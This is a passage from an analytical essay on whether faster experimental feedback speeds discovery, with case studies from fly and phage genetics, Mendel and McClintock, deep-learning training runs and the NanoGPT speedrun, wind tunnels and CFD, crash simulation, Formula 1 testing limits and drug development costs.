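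Platt's general claim is harder to accept. He picks his examples from successes, and he does not compare groups that worked on the same organism with and without the method. He also concedes that the habit is "partly due to the nature of the fields themselves". In high-energy physics, he says, experiments cost a million dollars, so it was worthwhile to argue about each one beforehand. Expense encouraged good method there, so cheap experiments might weaken it.

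The fly group also fits Platt's account poorly. Morgan found his mutants while looking for something else, and the mapping project was largely systematic measurement, which Platt accepts only as part of a chain of inference. Kohler thinks the flood of mutants forced Morgan's students to handle their data in a new way, and that the ideas of maps and crossing over emerged from this practice. If so, much of the progress that Platt credits to reasoning came from having abundant material.

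Delbrück's review *Bacterial viruses or bacteriophages* attributes the progress in phage research to four things: a standard experiment that followed one round of infection, concentration on a few phages, a proof about mutation, and the electron microscope. It doesn't list speed among them, though Delbrück may have taken it for granted.

### Discoveries in slow plants

Mendel worked out the basic ratios of inheritance in eight seasons with peas, which breed once a year, so genetics does not always need a fast-breeding organism. He made up for the wait with large counts and careful preparation. Peas fertilise themselves, so stray pollen seldom spoiled a cross, and he kept only traits he could classify without doubt. He could also see the shape and colour of seeds while they were still in the pod, and so count those traits in the next generation without sowing it. When a few large, well-planned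 rounds of experiments are enough, a slow-breeding organism delays progress less than its generation time suggests.

The longer delay came after Mendel published his results in 1866. He sent the article to botanists across Europe, but it drew hardly any response, according to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* (2022). Biologists took up his results only in 1900, 34 years later, whereas faster-breeding peas might have saved him several years of experiments.

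Barbara McClintock's work on maize is harder for the speed argument to explain, because she could have chosen a faster-breeding organism. In the 1940s, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, she found that some genetic elements can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Maize gives one crop a year in that climate, or two with a greenhouse or a winter field further south. But an ear carries hundreds of kernels, each a separate offspring. A kernel is pale when a mobile element sits in a pigment gene. If the element jumps out of the gene in one cell as the kernel grows, that cell's descendants make a coloured spot, and a larger spot means an earlier jump. In one harvest, McClintock could see thousands of these events in dividing cells, which she could not have seen in a faster organism without such a marker.

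Many biologists doubted that McClintock's transposable elements mattered beyond maize until others found similar ones in bacteria in the late 1960s. She received the Nobel Prize in 1983. Fast-breeding organisms helped to show that the phenomenon was general, but it was first discovered in maize, which breeds more slowly.

Both cases count against the strong claim that slow tests hold a field back regardless of its other advantages. They are consistent with the weaker claim that faster tests help, since a pea that bred in ten days would surely have been useful to Mendel. They are also rare successes that historians remember, and a fair test would include everyone who spent years crossing slow plants and found little. Markstein (2019), in a manual on fly research, says that a short life cycle is neither necessary nor sufficient for a great laboratory organism. Maize is evidence that it isn't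 necessary, and the unproductive decade in which flies served mainly for student projects is evidence that it isn't sufficient.

### Gifted people or good material

Fast fields may look productive only because gifted people choose them. Delbrück partly fits this explanation, since he was already an accomplished physicist when he arrived at Caltech in 1937 to learn fly genetics. But flies also breed quickly, and by his own account he switched to phages because the fly papers were unreadable and the phage experiments were simple. Luria, then in Italy, had separately become interested in phages, also for their simplicity.

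Sturtevant's case suggests that the flies themselves contributed to the group's success. According to a Caltech memoir of Sturtevant, he wrote a paper on the coat colours of horses, and Morgan then gave him a desk in the fly room, three months after the white-eyed fly appeared. He and Bridges were college students when they began the mapping project, and the group trained many others afterwards. Sturtevant was clearly gifted, but an undergraduate probably could not have got so far in a year or two with peas. Flies did not help everyone who bred them, though. William Castle at Harvard probably bred enough to find mutants before Morgan did, but he was studying fertility and counted pupae to save time, so he never inspected large numbers of adults.

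Mendel's work on two organisms helps separate the researcher's contribution from the organism's. After peas, he studied hawkweeds, small relatives of the dandelion, until 1870. He used the same method with the same care, but the hybrids bred true instead of splitting into the ratios he had found in peas. Hawkweeds mostly form seeds without fertilisation, which nobody knew at the time, so the offspring were copies of the mother plant, and faster breeding would only have produced the same misleading results sooner.

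## Training time and the progress of deep learning

Deep learning researchers wait for networks to train, much as geneticists wait for organisms to breed. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its errors with a number called the loss, calculates which way to shift each parameter to lower the loss, and shifts them all slightly. It repeats this step thousands or millions of times. To find out whether a new idea helps, a researcher usually trains one network with it and one without, then compares them on examples that neither was trained on.

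Nobody can reliably tell from a network's design how well it will learn, so researchers have to train it to find out. They can watch the loss during training and stop a run that is going badly, but a small improvement may not show until near the end.

### From six days to one hour

For decades, training neural networks took too long for anything but toy problems. Jeff Dean, a computer scientist at Google, recalls in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that he wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training networks in parallel, hoping that using 64 processors instead of one would let them solve more interesting tasks. The networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power of a 1990 machine. Improvements in ordinary chips supplied much of that. Researchers also turned to graphics processors (GPUs), chips built to draw images, which do many simple calculations at once.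 In 2008, Rajat Raina and colleagues found that GPUs ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times as fast as ordinary processors.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with 60 million parameters in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that training took five to six days on two GPUs made for video games. At that pace, one such machine could finish about 60 runs a year. The network's five best guesses left out the right label for 16% of photographs, according to Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*. The figure for the previous year's winner was 26%.

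In talks during the mid-2010s, Dean described how research changes with the length of a run. When runs take minutes or hours, researchers can work interactively, trying something and reacting to the result. Runs of one to four days are tolerable, but researchers make up for the wait by running many experiments in parallel. When runs take one to four weeks, they run only the most valuable experiments, and progress stalls. Dean advised against attempting runs of more than a month. He based this account on his judgement as a practitioner, not on measurements, but Google built its tools around the same idea. Google Research's *Computer Systems for Machine Learning* states the aim of running experiments on large, real datasets with a turnaround time "measured in hours not weeks".

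The simplest way to shorten a run is to split each batch of examples among more GPUs, but this soon stops helping because each GPU gets too few examples to use its full capacity. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) made the batch larger instead in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*. They started with a standard ImageNet network that took 29 hours to train on eight GPUs with 256 images per batch, then moved to 256 GPUs and 8,192 images per batch. The network still trained on every image 90 times, but in only about 14,000 steps instead of 450,000, so it had to learn as much from one step as it had from 32.

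Goyal and colleagues increased the batch from 256 to 8,192 images and multiplied the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, by the same factor of 32. If 32 small steps would all have pointed in roughly the same direction, one step 32 times as long ends up in about the same place. This assumption fails at the start of training, when the network changes quickly and the right direction changes with it, so they began with the old learning rate and raised it gradually over the first five passes through the data. Training took one hour and gave an error rate of 23.74% on the network's single best guess, compared with 23.60% for the small batches. Without the gradual start, the error was 24.84%. Accuracy also fell when the batch grew much beyond 8,192 images.

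### Shorter loops or larger models

As with the faster equipment in the 12-day cycle, researchers with faster computers can either finish the same run sooner or train a larger network in the same time. Only the first speeds up feedback, and deep learning researchers have done both.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the size of their network depended mainly on the memory of their GPUs and on how much training time they were willing to tolerate. They decided how long they would wait and made the network as large as that allowed. Dean expected others to do the same, and wrote that if a single chip could solve a given problem in reasonable time, people would often want to solve larger problems. He cited an OpenAI estimate that the computation used for prominent results was doubling every 3.43 months, or growing about elevenfold a year. Chips did not improve nearly that fast, so researchers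 must have been using many more of them or running them for longer.

The largest training runs have become longer. NVIDIA announced in June 2026 that 8,192 of its GPUs had completed a benchmark based on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, in 2.02 minutes. But the benchmark stops at a set quality target, well short of a finished model. The company DeepSeek reported that training the full model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs, which is about 57 days. On Dean's scale, that is too long for an experiment. DeepSeek could attempt it because this was the final step, after much smaller experiments had settled most of the design.

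Goyal and colleagues come closer to a clean test of shorter feedback loops because they kept the network, the data and (nearly) the accuracy the same. In 29 hours, a laboratory with 256 GPUs can run either 32 experiments side by side or 29 one after another, each taking an hour. Running them one after another with large batches therefore lowers throughput by about 10%, but it lets each result guide the next experiment. By the reasoning of Loch and colleagues, this is well worth doing when ideas build on each other, but not when the researcher only wants to scan a fixed list of settings. Goyal and colleagues measured training speed, not whether faster training led to faster discoveries.

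University researchers have few GPUs but can still run small experiments quickly, so they offer another way to look at the question. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, large technology firms and elite universities took a growing part in the main AI conferences, at the expense of less prestigious universities. That fits the view that computing power matters, though firms also had more data and hired many professors in those years. It also can't separate scale from speed, since a laboratory with more GPUs can run both larger and faster experiments.

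Academics who want to train a large model can pay for more GPUs or wait longer on the ones they have. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic researchers about their equipment and measured how long it would take to reproduce published models on it. It found that academics can train more than they commonly assume, partly because efficient settings save a good deal of time. But the study measured whether academics can train a model at all, and being able to train a model once in several weeks is very different from being able to experiment with it.

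I think the academic record suggests that short experiments are enough to develop ideas whose benefits show up at small scale, but that no number of them can replace large-scale training for ideas that help only in very large networks. FlashAttention (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which came largely from Stanford, is an example of the first kind. It speeds up a central operation in language models by moving less data between a GPU's fast and slow memory. It gives the same output as the ordinary method, so its inventors could check most of what mattered in short runs.

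In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that the available chips speed up some ideas far more than others. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because researchers worked out the main training algorithm long before they had chips that could run it well. A more recent example is the capsule network, designed to help image recognition cope with changes of viewpoint. It relies on operations other than large matrix multiplications, so it runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that deep learning researchers use.

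Researchers can run hundreds of trials of an idea that suits the chips in the time it takes to run a handful for one that doesn't, and the extra tuning makes the first idea look even better. Weitzman's search rule also favors ideas that suit the chips, because a longer wait makes an option less worth investigating. This bias can then influence the design of the next generation of chips. Dean notes that a chip takes 18 to 24 months to design and install and has to stay useful for at least three years, so designers must guess what researchers will be running two to five years ahead. The safest guess is that researchers will run more of what they run now. Hooker's claim is hard to test, though, because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done, and some of them may be worse.

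### Small runs as tests of large ones

A laboratory can't try every idea in a 57-day run, so it tests ideas in small runs first. This works only if results at small scale predict results at large scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as model size, training data and computation increase. The loss is roughly proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is the computation used in training, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, so a researcher can train several small models and extend the line to estimate the loss of a larger one.

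OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance, including its final loss on a set of code, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation.

To compare two methods, a researcher needs to know how the loss of each changes with computation. Suppose method A reaches a loss of 3.30 in a small run, and its loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computation, while method B starts at 3.40 and its loss falls by 12%. After one tenfold increase, A still has the lower loss, 2.97 compared with 2.99. After two, B has the lower loss, 2.63 compared with 2.67. A researcher who ran only the small test would choose A, which is worse at the largest scale, and running that test a hundred times faster wouldn't change the result.

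Trends fitted to small experiments can also mislead. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with ten times more computation should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the length of each run. To check their result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and it did better on most tests than an earlier 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same computation. Until then, several laboratories had relied on many careful small experiments and built models far too large for their data.

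The best values for other settings also change with scale. A guide to training small language models, hosted by Mintlify, recommends five-minute runs of a 12-layer model for quick experiments, but reports that a batch size tuned on that model was too small for a 26-layer one.

Loss is itself a proxy for what users want from a model. On one test in the GPT-4 report, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still.

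Some problems appear only at large scale. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* relays an unnamed practitioner's account of a bug that slowed the first attempt to train GPT-4. The GPUs were adding up numbers in a 16-bit format, which loses precision as the total grows. In that format, a running total of ones gets stuck at 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. A test that adds only a few hundred ones never reaches that limit. The account is second-hand, but the practitioner's expectation that new failures will keep appearing at each larger scale is plausible.

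### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The target comes from a 45-minute run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Jordan (2024) sets the rules and keeps the records in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Results vary between runs, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% chance that luck explains the result.

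The latest time in the table was claimed in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). The paper's model receives hints looked up from n-grams, which are short sequences of words or word fragments.

| Date | Time | Change behind the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's run |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, new way of encoding word positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer |
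| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention software |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 min | Smaller batches |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 77th record |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s (claimed) | N-gram hints |

Brunborg gives the previous record as 39.9 seconds and says the new gain is larger than all the others since 2025 combined. This is true as a ratio, since the new record cut the time about sixfold, while the earlier records together cut it a little over fivefold. Measured in seconds, the new gain is much smaller than the earlier ones combined.

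The contest is also a small test of whether shorter runs bring faster progress. Nineteen records fell between October 2024 and January 2025, as runs shrank from 25 minutes to three. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. The record stalled even though runs a fifteenth of their original length should have made the next improvement easier to find. Waiting for the run had evidently stopped being the bottleneck. Preparing the code for the GPUs took about five minutes the first time, longer than the training. Jordan banned one setting that saved three seconds of timed training but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

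People's time costs far more than the runs. In July 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, a 1.43-minute run on eight GPUs costs 57 cents. AI agents have begun to try to replace some of that labour with computing power. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours, on a variant of the contest that counts training steps. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 steps of the best human entry.

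An earlier analysis by METR (2026) sorted the 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7 in the 31-fold speed-up, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. So the fast test was mostly useful for finding out which existing ideas worked and how well they worked together. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

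Muon, an optimizer, is the only invention that METR names as having reached very large models. An optimizer is the rule that turns the calculated directions into changes in the parameters, and most optimizers treat each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a grid of numbers and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Doing this exactly would take too long, so Muon uses an approximation that adds less than 2% to the training time. Jordan reports that the model then needs about a third less text to reach the same loss. Many of Muon's design choices came from an even faster contest on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images.

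The large Chinese language models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted Muon. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Its developer, Moonshot AI, found that training with Muon became unstable and had to limit some of the model's internal scores. The small speedrun had identified a good method but had not revealed this problem.

Other records will probably transfer less well to larger models. Jordan thinks methods that impose extra structure on the network are unlikely to scale. His example is logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw scores for the next word can get. But contestants borrowed that idea from Google's Gemma 2, a much larger model, so his prediction is uncertain. Contestants later set records by removing the first attention layer and another early layer, which may suit only a small network. N-gram hints may also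 help only small networks, since a large model has probably already learned most common word sequences.

Jordan also tried the recipe of 18 October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, or about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the recipes of that day were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. One comparison measures cost and the other speed, but most of the gain seems to have carried over to a model twelve times larger.

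The contest is much less likely to find methods that do badly in small models and well in large ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calls the speedrun a "model organism" for progress in algorithms, but warns that it misses effects that depend on scale and that contestants exploit quirks of the benchmark. METR cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains in language models came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. A three-minute test of a model with 124 million parameters would tend to understate the benefits of such innovations, so contestants who choose methods by their results on the test would tend to discard them.

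## Wind tunnels, test rigs and simulators

Building the finished product to see whether it works is seldom practical. A prototype aircraft, for example, takes years to build and can kill its pilot. Engineers therefore start with something smaller or simpler, such as a model wing in a wind tunnel, a part clamped in a rig, or a computer simulation. These are proxy tests, like the small training runs in deep learning, and aircraft designers have spent more than a century learning how far to trust them.

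### The Wright brothers' wooden box

Wilbur and Orville Wright flew one glider in 1900 and another in 1901. They predicted lift by multiplying the wing's area, the square of the air speed, a coefficient for the pressure of moving air, and a number for the wing's shape and angle. They took that number from tables published by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. According to NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models*, the 1901 glider produced only a third of the predicted lift.

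The failure didn't show the Wright brothers which number was wrong, and they could test only one combination of numbers a year. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* estimates that finding a workable design at that pace could have taken several lifetimes.

For their first quick test, the Wright brothers fixed a curved plate and a flat plate to a wheel that turned freely, so that the lift on one pulled against the drag on the other, and mounted the wheel on a bicycle's handlebars. If Lilienthal's figures were right, the two forces would cancel and the wheel would stay still. When they pedalled hard, the wheel turned. But the wind on a Dayton street was hard to control, so they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan.

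*Kitty Hawk in a Box* describes two balances that the Wright brothers made from hacksaw blades and bits of wire and placed in their wind tunnel. One compared the lift on a model wing with the force of the same wind on flat metal plates, and the other compared the wing's drag with its lift. In both, a pointer moved over a protractor, and its angle gave the ratio of the two forces. A gust increased both forces together, so the angle hardly changed and the fan didn't have to blow steadily.

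The models were strips of thin steel that the brothers hammered and soldered into shape. According to NPS History, they tested more than 200 in about two months, or roughly three a day. NASA gives a figure of 100 to 200. It says the brothers then ran slower tests on about 30 of the best, in which only one feature differed from model to model.

Lilienthal's tables turned out to be largely right, but the pressure coefficient in the lift formula was wrong. Engineers had long used 0.005, and the true value is about 0.0033, so the formula overstated lift by half. With that error alone, the glider would have produced two thirds of the predicted lift, but it produced only a third. Some of the remaining gap came from the wing's outline as seen from above, which the tunnel tests showed had a considerable effect on lift.

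The tunnel could not give the correct coefficient, because its balances measured only ratios. NASA's *Unpowered aircraft* says the brothers calculated it from their flight tests. They needed the slow flight tests to set the scale and the fast tunnel tests to find how lift changes with shape.

The Wright brothers' 1902 glider had nearly the same wing area and weight as its predecessor, but its wings were longer and narrower. The brothers made nearly a thousand flights that year, according to the Smithsonian's *The Wright Brothers*. Part of the glider's success came from better steering, which they worked out in the air. According to Centennial of Flight, they never tested the 1902 wing in the tunnel. They designed it from the trends they had seen in other shapes tested there.

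### Designing from tables

William Durand and Everett Lesley, engineers at Stanford University, applied the same idea to propellers on a larger scale. A propeller blade is a wing that spins while it moves forward, and the theory of the time could not predict its performance well enough for design. Durand and Lesley used parameter variation, which means repeatedly measuring a device while systematically changing its dimensions and operating conditions. Just Car Guy's *The Durand Lesley propeller collection* (2015) describes how they varied the blade shape, air speed and rotation speed. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti later used these tests as a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*.

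An early report covered 48 model propellers. Five dimensions are enough to produce that many shapes, if one has three possible values and the other four have two each. Adding three more dimensions with two values each would raise the number to 384.

Without theory, the need to test each model under many operating conditions would have multiplied the work again. A propeller's efficiency depends mostly on a single ratio, the air speed divided by the product of the rotation rate and the diameter. For a nine-foot propeller that turns 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 150 feet per second, the ratio is 150 / (25 × 9), or 0.67. A three-foot model that turns 30 times a second in a 60-foot-per-second wind has the same ratio, so it should have about the same efficiency. Each model therefore needed only one curve of efficiency against the ratio, which applied to propellers of the same shape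 at any size.

An aircraft designer could then calculate the ratio for the planned aircraft, look up the most efficient blade shape at that ratio, and scale it up, without needing to know why that shape was best. Results for poor blades were as useful as results for good ones, because a blade that was poor for one aircraft might suit another, and every later designer could use the tables without repeating the tests. In the search problems of Loch and colleagues, by contrast, a test has no further use once the searcher finds the right candidate.

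The tables were reliable only if a small propeller in a tunnel behaved like a large one in flight. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, checked this by testing propellers on a flying aircraft and comparing the results with those from tunnel models of similar form. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes how research engineers similarly test theories to find out how well they work as design tools, rather than whether they are true.

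### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) turns such theories into a test that runs on a computer. The program divides the space around a digital aircraft into many small cells and solves approximate equations of air flow for each. Pradeep Raj, an aerospace engineer at Virginia Tech, explains the appeal of CFD in *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design* (2024). In the traditional process, specialists in aerodynamics, structures and controls took turns analysing a design, and one cycle lasted many weeks or months, so a project could not fit in enough cycles to explore a wide range of designs.

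Up to 70% of an aircraft's lifetime cost is settled by the end of the first stage of design, yet companies typically spend only 1 to 2% of their resources on that stage. The results of a slow test, however accurate, arrive after designers have made the decisions that those results could have improved. The simplest computational fluid dynamics (CFD) programs give a rough answer in seconds or minutes.

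Boeing told the US Senate that it tested 77 wings in wind tunnels to arrive at the wing of the 767 in 1980, and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. A chart in *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) shows the count falling to 38 and then 18 for airliners in between. The exact numbers depend on what counts as a wing, and Boeing (2003) had put the 767's total at "more than 50".

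Total testing increased even though wind tunnel tests fell to a seventh of their starting level, because computational fluid dynamics (CFD) runs rose to 60 times theirs (Boeing, 2008). Designers tried far more shapes on the computer and sent only the promising ones to the tunnel. The wings also improved. One later wing was faster than those of the 757 and 767 generation despite being 21% thicker, which leaves more room for structure and fuel.

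These are a manufacturer's figures, and CFD was not the only thing that changed. Boeing's engineers had also learned from five earlier airliners when they designed the 787, and that alone would have saved some tests. Still, Boeing's experience is fairly good evidence for the weak claim about fast feedback, because the task and the company stayed the same while the tests got faster. It is weaker evidence for the strong claim, because airliners improved steadily over those decades but their rate of improvement did not rise anywhere near 60-fold.

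Engineers also trust CFD more in some areas than in others. Spalart's *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace* maps the areas of aircraft design at Boeing where CFD is well established, where it has made some headway, and where it remains a future opportunity.

### Why small models and simulators mislead

Air flows differently around a small wing than around a large one of the same shape. Engineers compare the two flows using the Reynolds number, which is speed times length times air density, divided by the air's viscosity (its resistance to flowing). The lower the number, the more viscosity matters. A one-twentieth-scale model, tested in the same air at the same speed, has one-twentieth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. The layer of air slowed by the surface is then thicker relative to the wing, which changes the drag and the point where the flow separates from the wing.

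An airliner cruises at over 80% of the speed of sound, and the shock waves that form on its wings depend on that percentage. The model has to be tested at the same percentage, so engineers can't blow the air 20 times faster. Instead, some tunnels compress or chill the air to make it denser, which only partly closes the gap. During development of the 777, Boeing tested models at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million, but the aircraft cruises at 40 to 50 million. The engineers measured how the results changed within the range they could reach and extrapolated the trend to about three times the top of that range.

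Simulators don't have this problem, because a program can use any Reynolds number. But most CFD programs in everyday use don't follow each swirl of turbulent air. They calculate the average flow and estimate the effect of the swirls with an approximate formula. This works well where air follows the surface, as it does over a wing in cruise, but badly where the flow separates from the surface and breaks up into eddies, as it does when a wing stalls. Raj concludes that, after six decades of progress, the standard methods still don't produce credible data for flows dominated by separation. Methods that calculate the larger eddies directly do better, but they need far more computing power and are not yet in widespread use.

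Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the fast test, is most accurate in cruise and least accurate near the limits of safe flight, where a mistake is most dangerous. Tinoco, whose chart is among the best evidence for CFD, limits his account of its accuracy to airliners at high speed.

Engineers have also begun to train neural networks on stored CFD results to predict the flow around a new shape in seconds. That could multiply the number of shapes a designer can try. But a network trained on standard CFD will also learn CFD's errors in separated flow, and it will be least reliable on shapes unlike those it was trained on. As with any imperfect proxy, a very large search would tend to pick out shapes whose performance the network overestimates.

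Engineers usually correct wind-tunnel predictions by comparing earlier predictions with flight results. If three earlier airliners each had 2% less drag in flight than their tunnel tests predicted, engineers can take 2% off the prediction for the next one. The correction holds only while the new design resembles the old ones. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude did something similar with model ships. He scaled up the resistance from waves, calculated the friction of water on the hull separately, and used the performance of full-size ships to show that the method worked.

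Unlike earlier airliners, the 787 had much of its structure made of layered composite material instead of metal. In a ground test in 2009, layers in the wing structure separated at a load that the computer model had predicted it would bear. Boeing modified the airframe, and on 30 November the wings withstood the highest load expected in service without damage, according to Aerospace Testing International. The aircraft first flew two weeks later. In March 2010 it passed a test at 150% of that load, with the wings bending upwards by about 25 feet. Simulation had worked well for the wing's outer shape, for which Boeing needed to test only 11 wings in the tunnel, but it failed on a part of the structure where engineers had less experience to help them correct its errors.

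### Crashing cars on a computer

A physical crash test destroys a prototype that takes engineers months to build by hand, so car designers have a strong reason to simulate crashes. In the 1980s, seven German carmakers jointly simulated a complete car hitting a barrier head-on. The computer finished the run overnight, so an engineer could change the thickness of a beam one day and see the effect the next.

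BMW's engineers had to get crash simulations of a bare body shell hitting a rigid wall to run successfully before they added trim and moved on to complete cars. By early 2006 the company had run more than 1,500 simulations with one program, according to Engineer Live. Each simulated car included a crash dummy and airbags, and the engineers could see what happened to any part at any instant, which is hard to do in a real collision.

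According to a post on iMechanica, a forum for researchers in mechanics, BMW set out to largely eliminate prototypes, so its designers now get their first physical crash results after the company has made the tools for mass production, when changes are extremely expensive. They also no longer have earlier test results for calibrating the simulation. BMW responded by making predictiveness its most important criterion, and in 2009 it set up a new benchmark for comparing crash simulation programs.

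I think replacing a slow test with a fast one raises a general difficulty, because the slow test is also used to check the fast one. Prototypes were used to test both the car and the simulator, and the savings come from giving up both uses. Old crash data is enough to check the simulator while each new model resembles the last, but checking it for a car with an unfamiliar structure would be harder. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation* describes simulated crashes now entering the official approval of new cars, after about 20 years of development, which suggests that the simulations have earned a good deal of trust.

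### Rationed tests in Formula 1

Boeing and BMW chose how many tests to run, but in Formula 1 the governing body, the FIA, sets a limit. A car's cornering speed depends heavily on the air pressing it onto the track, and teams used to spend whatever they could afford on improving this.

The regulations in FIA (2026) divide the year into six periods and limit the number of tunnel runs, the hours the wind is on, and the hours the team occupies the tunnel in each period. A run starts when the air speed passes 5 metres per second and ends when it drops below that, and the team may not alter the model while the wind is on. The regulations also limit CFD. Without those limits, teams would presumably move their testing to the computer, as Boeing did.

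The FIA also bars teams from getting several results out of one run. A model's bodywork must be the same on both sides, so a team cannot try one design on the left and another on the right, and teams may not set up a run to obtain separate results for separate parts. Loch and colleagues recommend the banned methods to designers whose components can be tested independently, and the FIA evidently expected teams to use them.

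The rules limit how closely wind tunnel tests can match track conditions, as well as how many can be run. Models can be at most 60% of full size, and the air must be at normal pressure and move no faster than 50 metres per second. A car at 300 kilometres an hour is moving at 83 metres per second, so the model's Reynolds number is at most 0.6 × 50/83, or 36%, of the real car's.

Since 2021, a Formula 1 team's aerodynamic testing allowance has depended on its championship position. In the first half of that year, the champions got 90% of a standard amount of testing, the fifth-placed team 100% and the last-placed team 112.5% (RaceFans, 2020). The gap widened in later seasons. The allowances change twice a year with the championship order (Smith, 2025, *Which teams will benefit from revised F1 aero testing allocation?*). The rules aim to lower costs and make racing closer, according to Formula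 1's *How F1's new sliding scale aero testing rules work*.

This is a rare case of an authority allowing different amounts of testing to competitors with the same goal. It should be a good way to measure the value of an extra test, but there seems to be no academic study of it, only press commentary. The Race's *How F1 teams broke the ground effect era* judges that the sliding scale and the spending cap worked better than any other part of the rules that came in around 2022. But both began in 2021, so closer racing since then could be due to either. The scale also gives the most tests to the teams that were already slowest, so simply comparing teams would make extra testing look harmful.

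There is also reason to expect a small effect. Under the 2021 scale, the last team could run 25% more tests than the champions. If each test were a random draw from a bell curve, going from 100 tests to 125 would raise the expected best result by about 3%. If the draws came from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, it would rise by about 12%. Differences in skill between teams could easily be larger. In *Why F1's revolutionary success handicap could change the sport*, Otmar Szafnauer, then head of the Aston Martin team, said he expected the limits to reward teams with an efficient tunnel programme, who get repeatable results and "don't have to do experiments twice". A team that has to run every test twice to be sure of the answer loses half its allowance, far more than the scale takes from the champions.

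## Drug development and tests that predict poorly

Aircraft engineers can correct a wind tunnel's errors by comparing its results with how the aircraft flies. Drug researchers get far fewer corrections because they use cells and animals to choose among thousands of compounds, and only the few they select reach patients. Nobody learns how the rejected compounds would have done. Between 1950 and 2010, laboratory tests for new drugs became far faster and cheaper, but the number of new medicines per research dollar fell about a hundredfold.

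### From compound to medicine

A promising compound first goes through nonclinical testing in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then check its safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials measure its benefits in larger groups. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated averages for each stage from trial contracts, FDA records and earlier studies.

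| Stage | Length | Cash cost per drug | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 31 months | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 28 months | $7.1 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 34 months | $21.0 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 38 months | $89.3 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 months | $2.6 million | 88% |

The phases overlap, so the whole path takes about 117 months, or just under ten years. About 8.5% of compounds that enter nonclinical testing are approved, so a company starts testing about 12 for each one approved.

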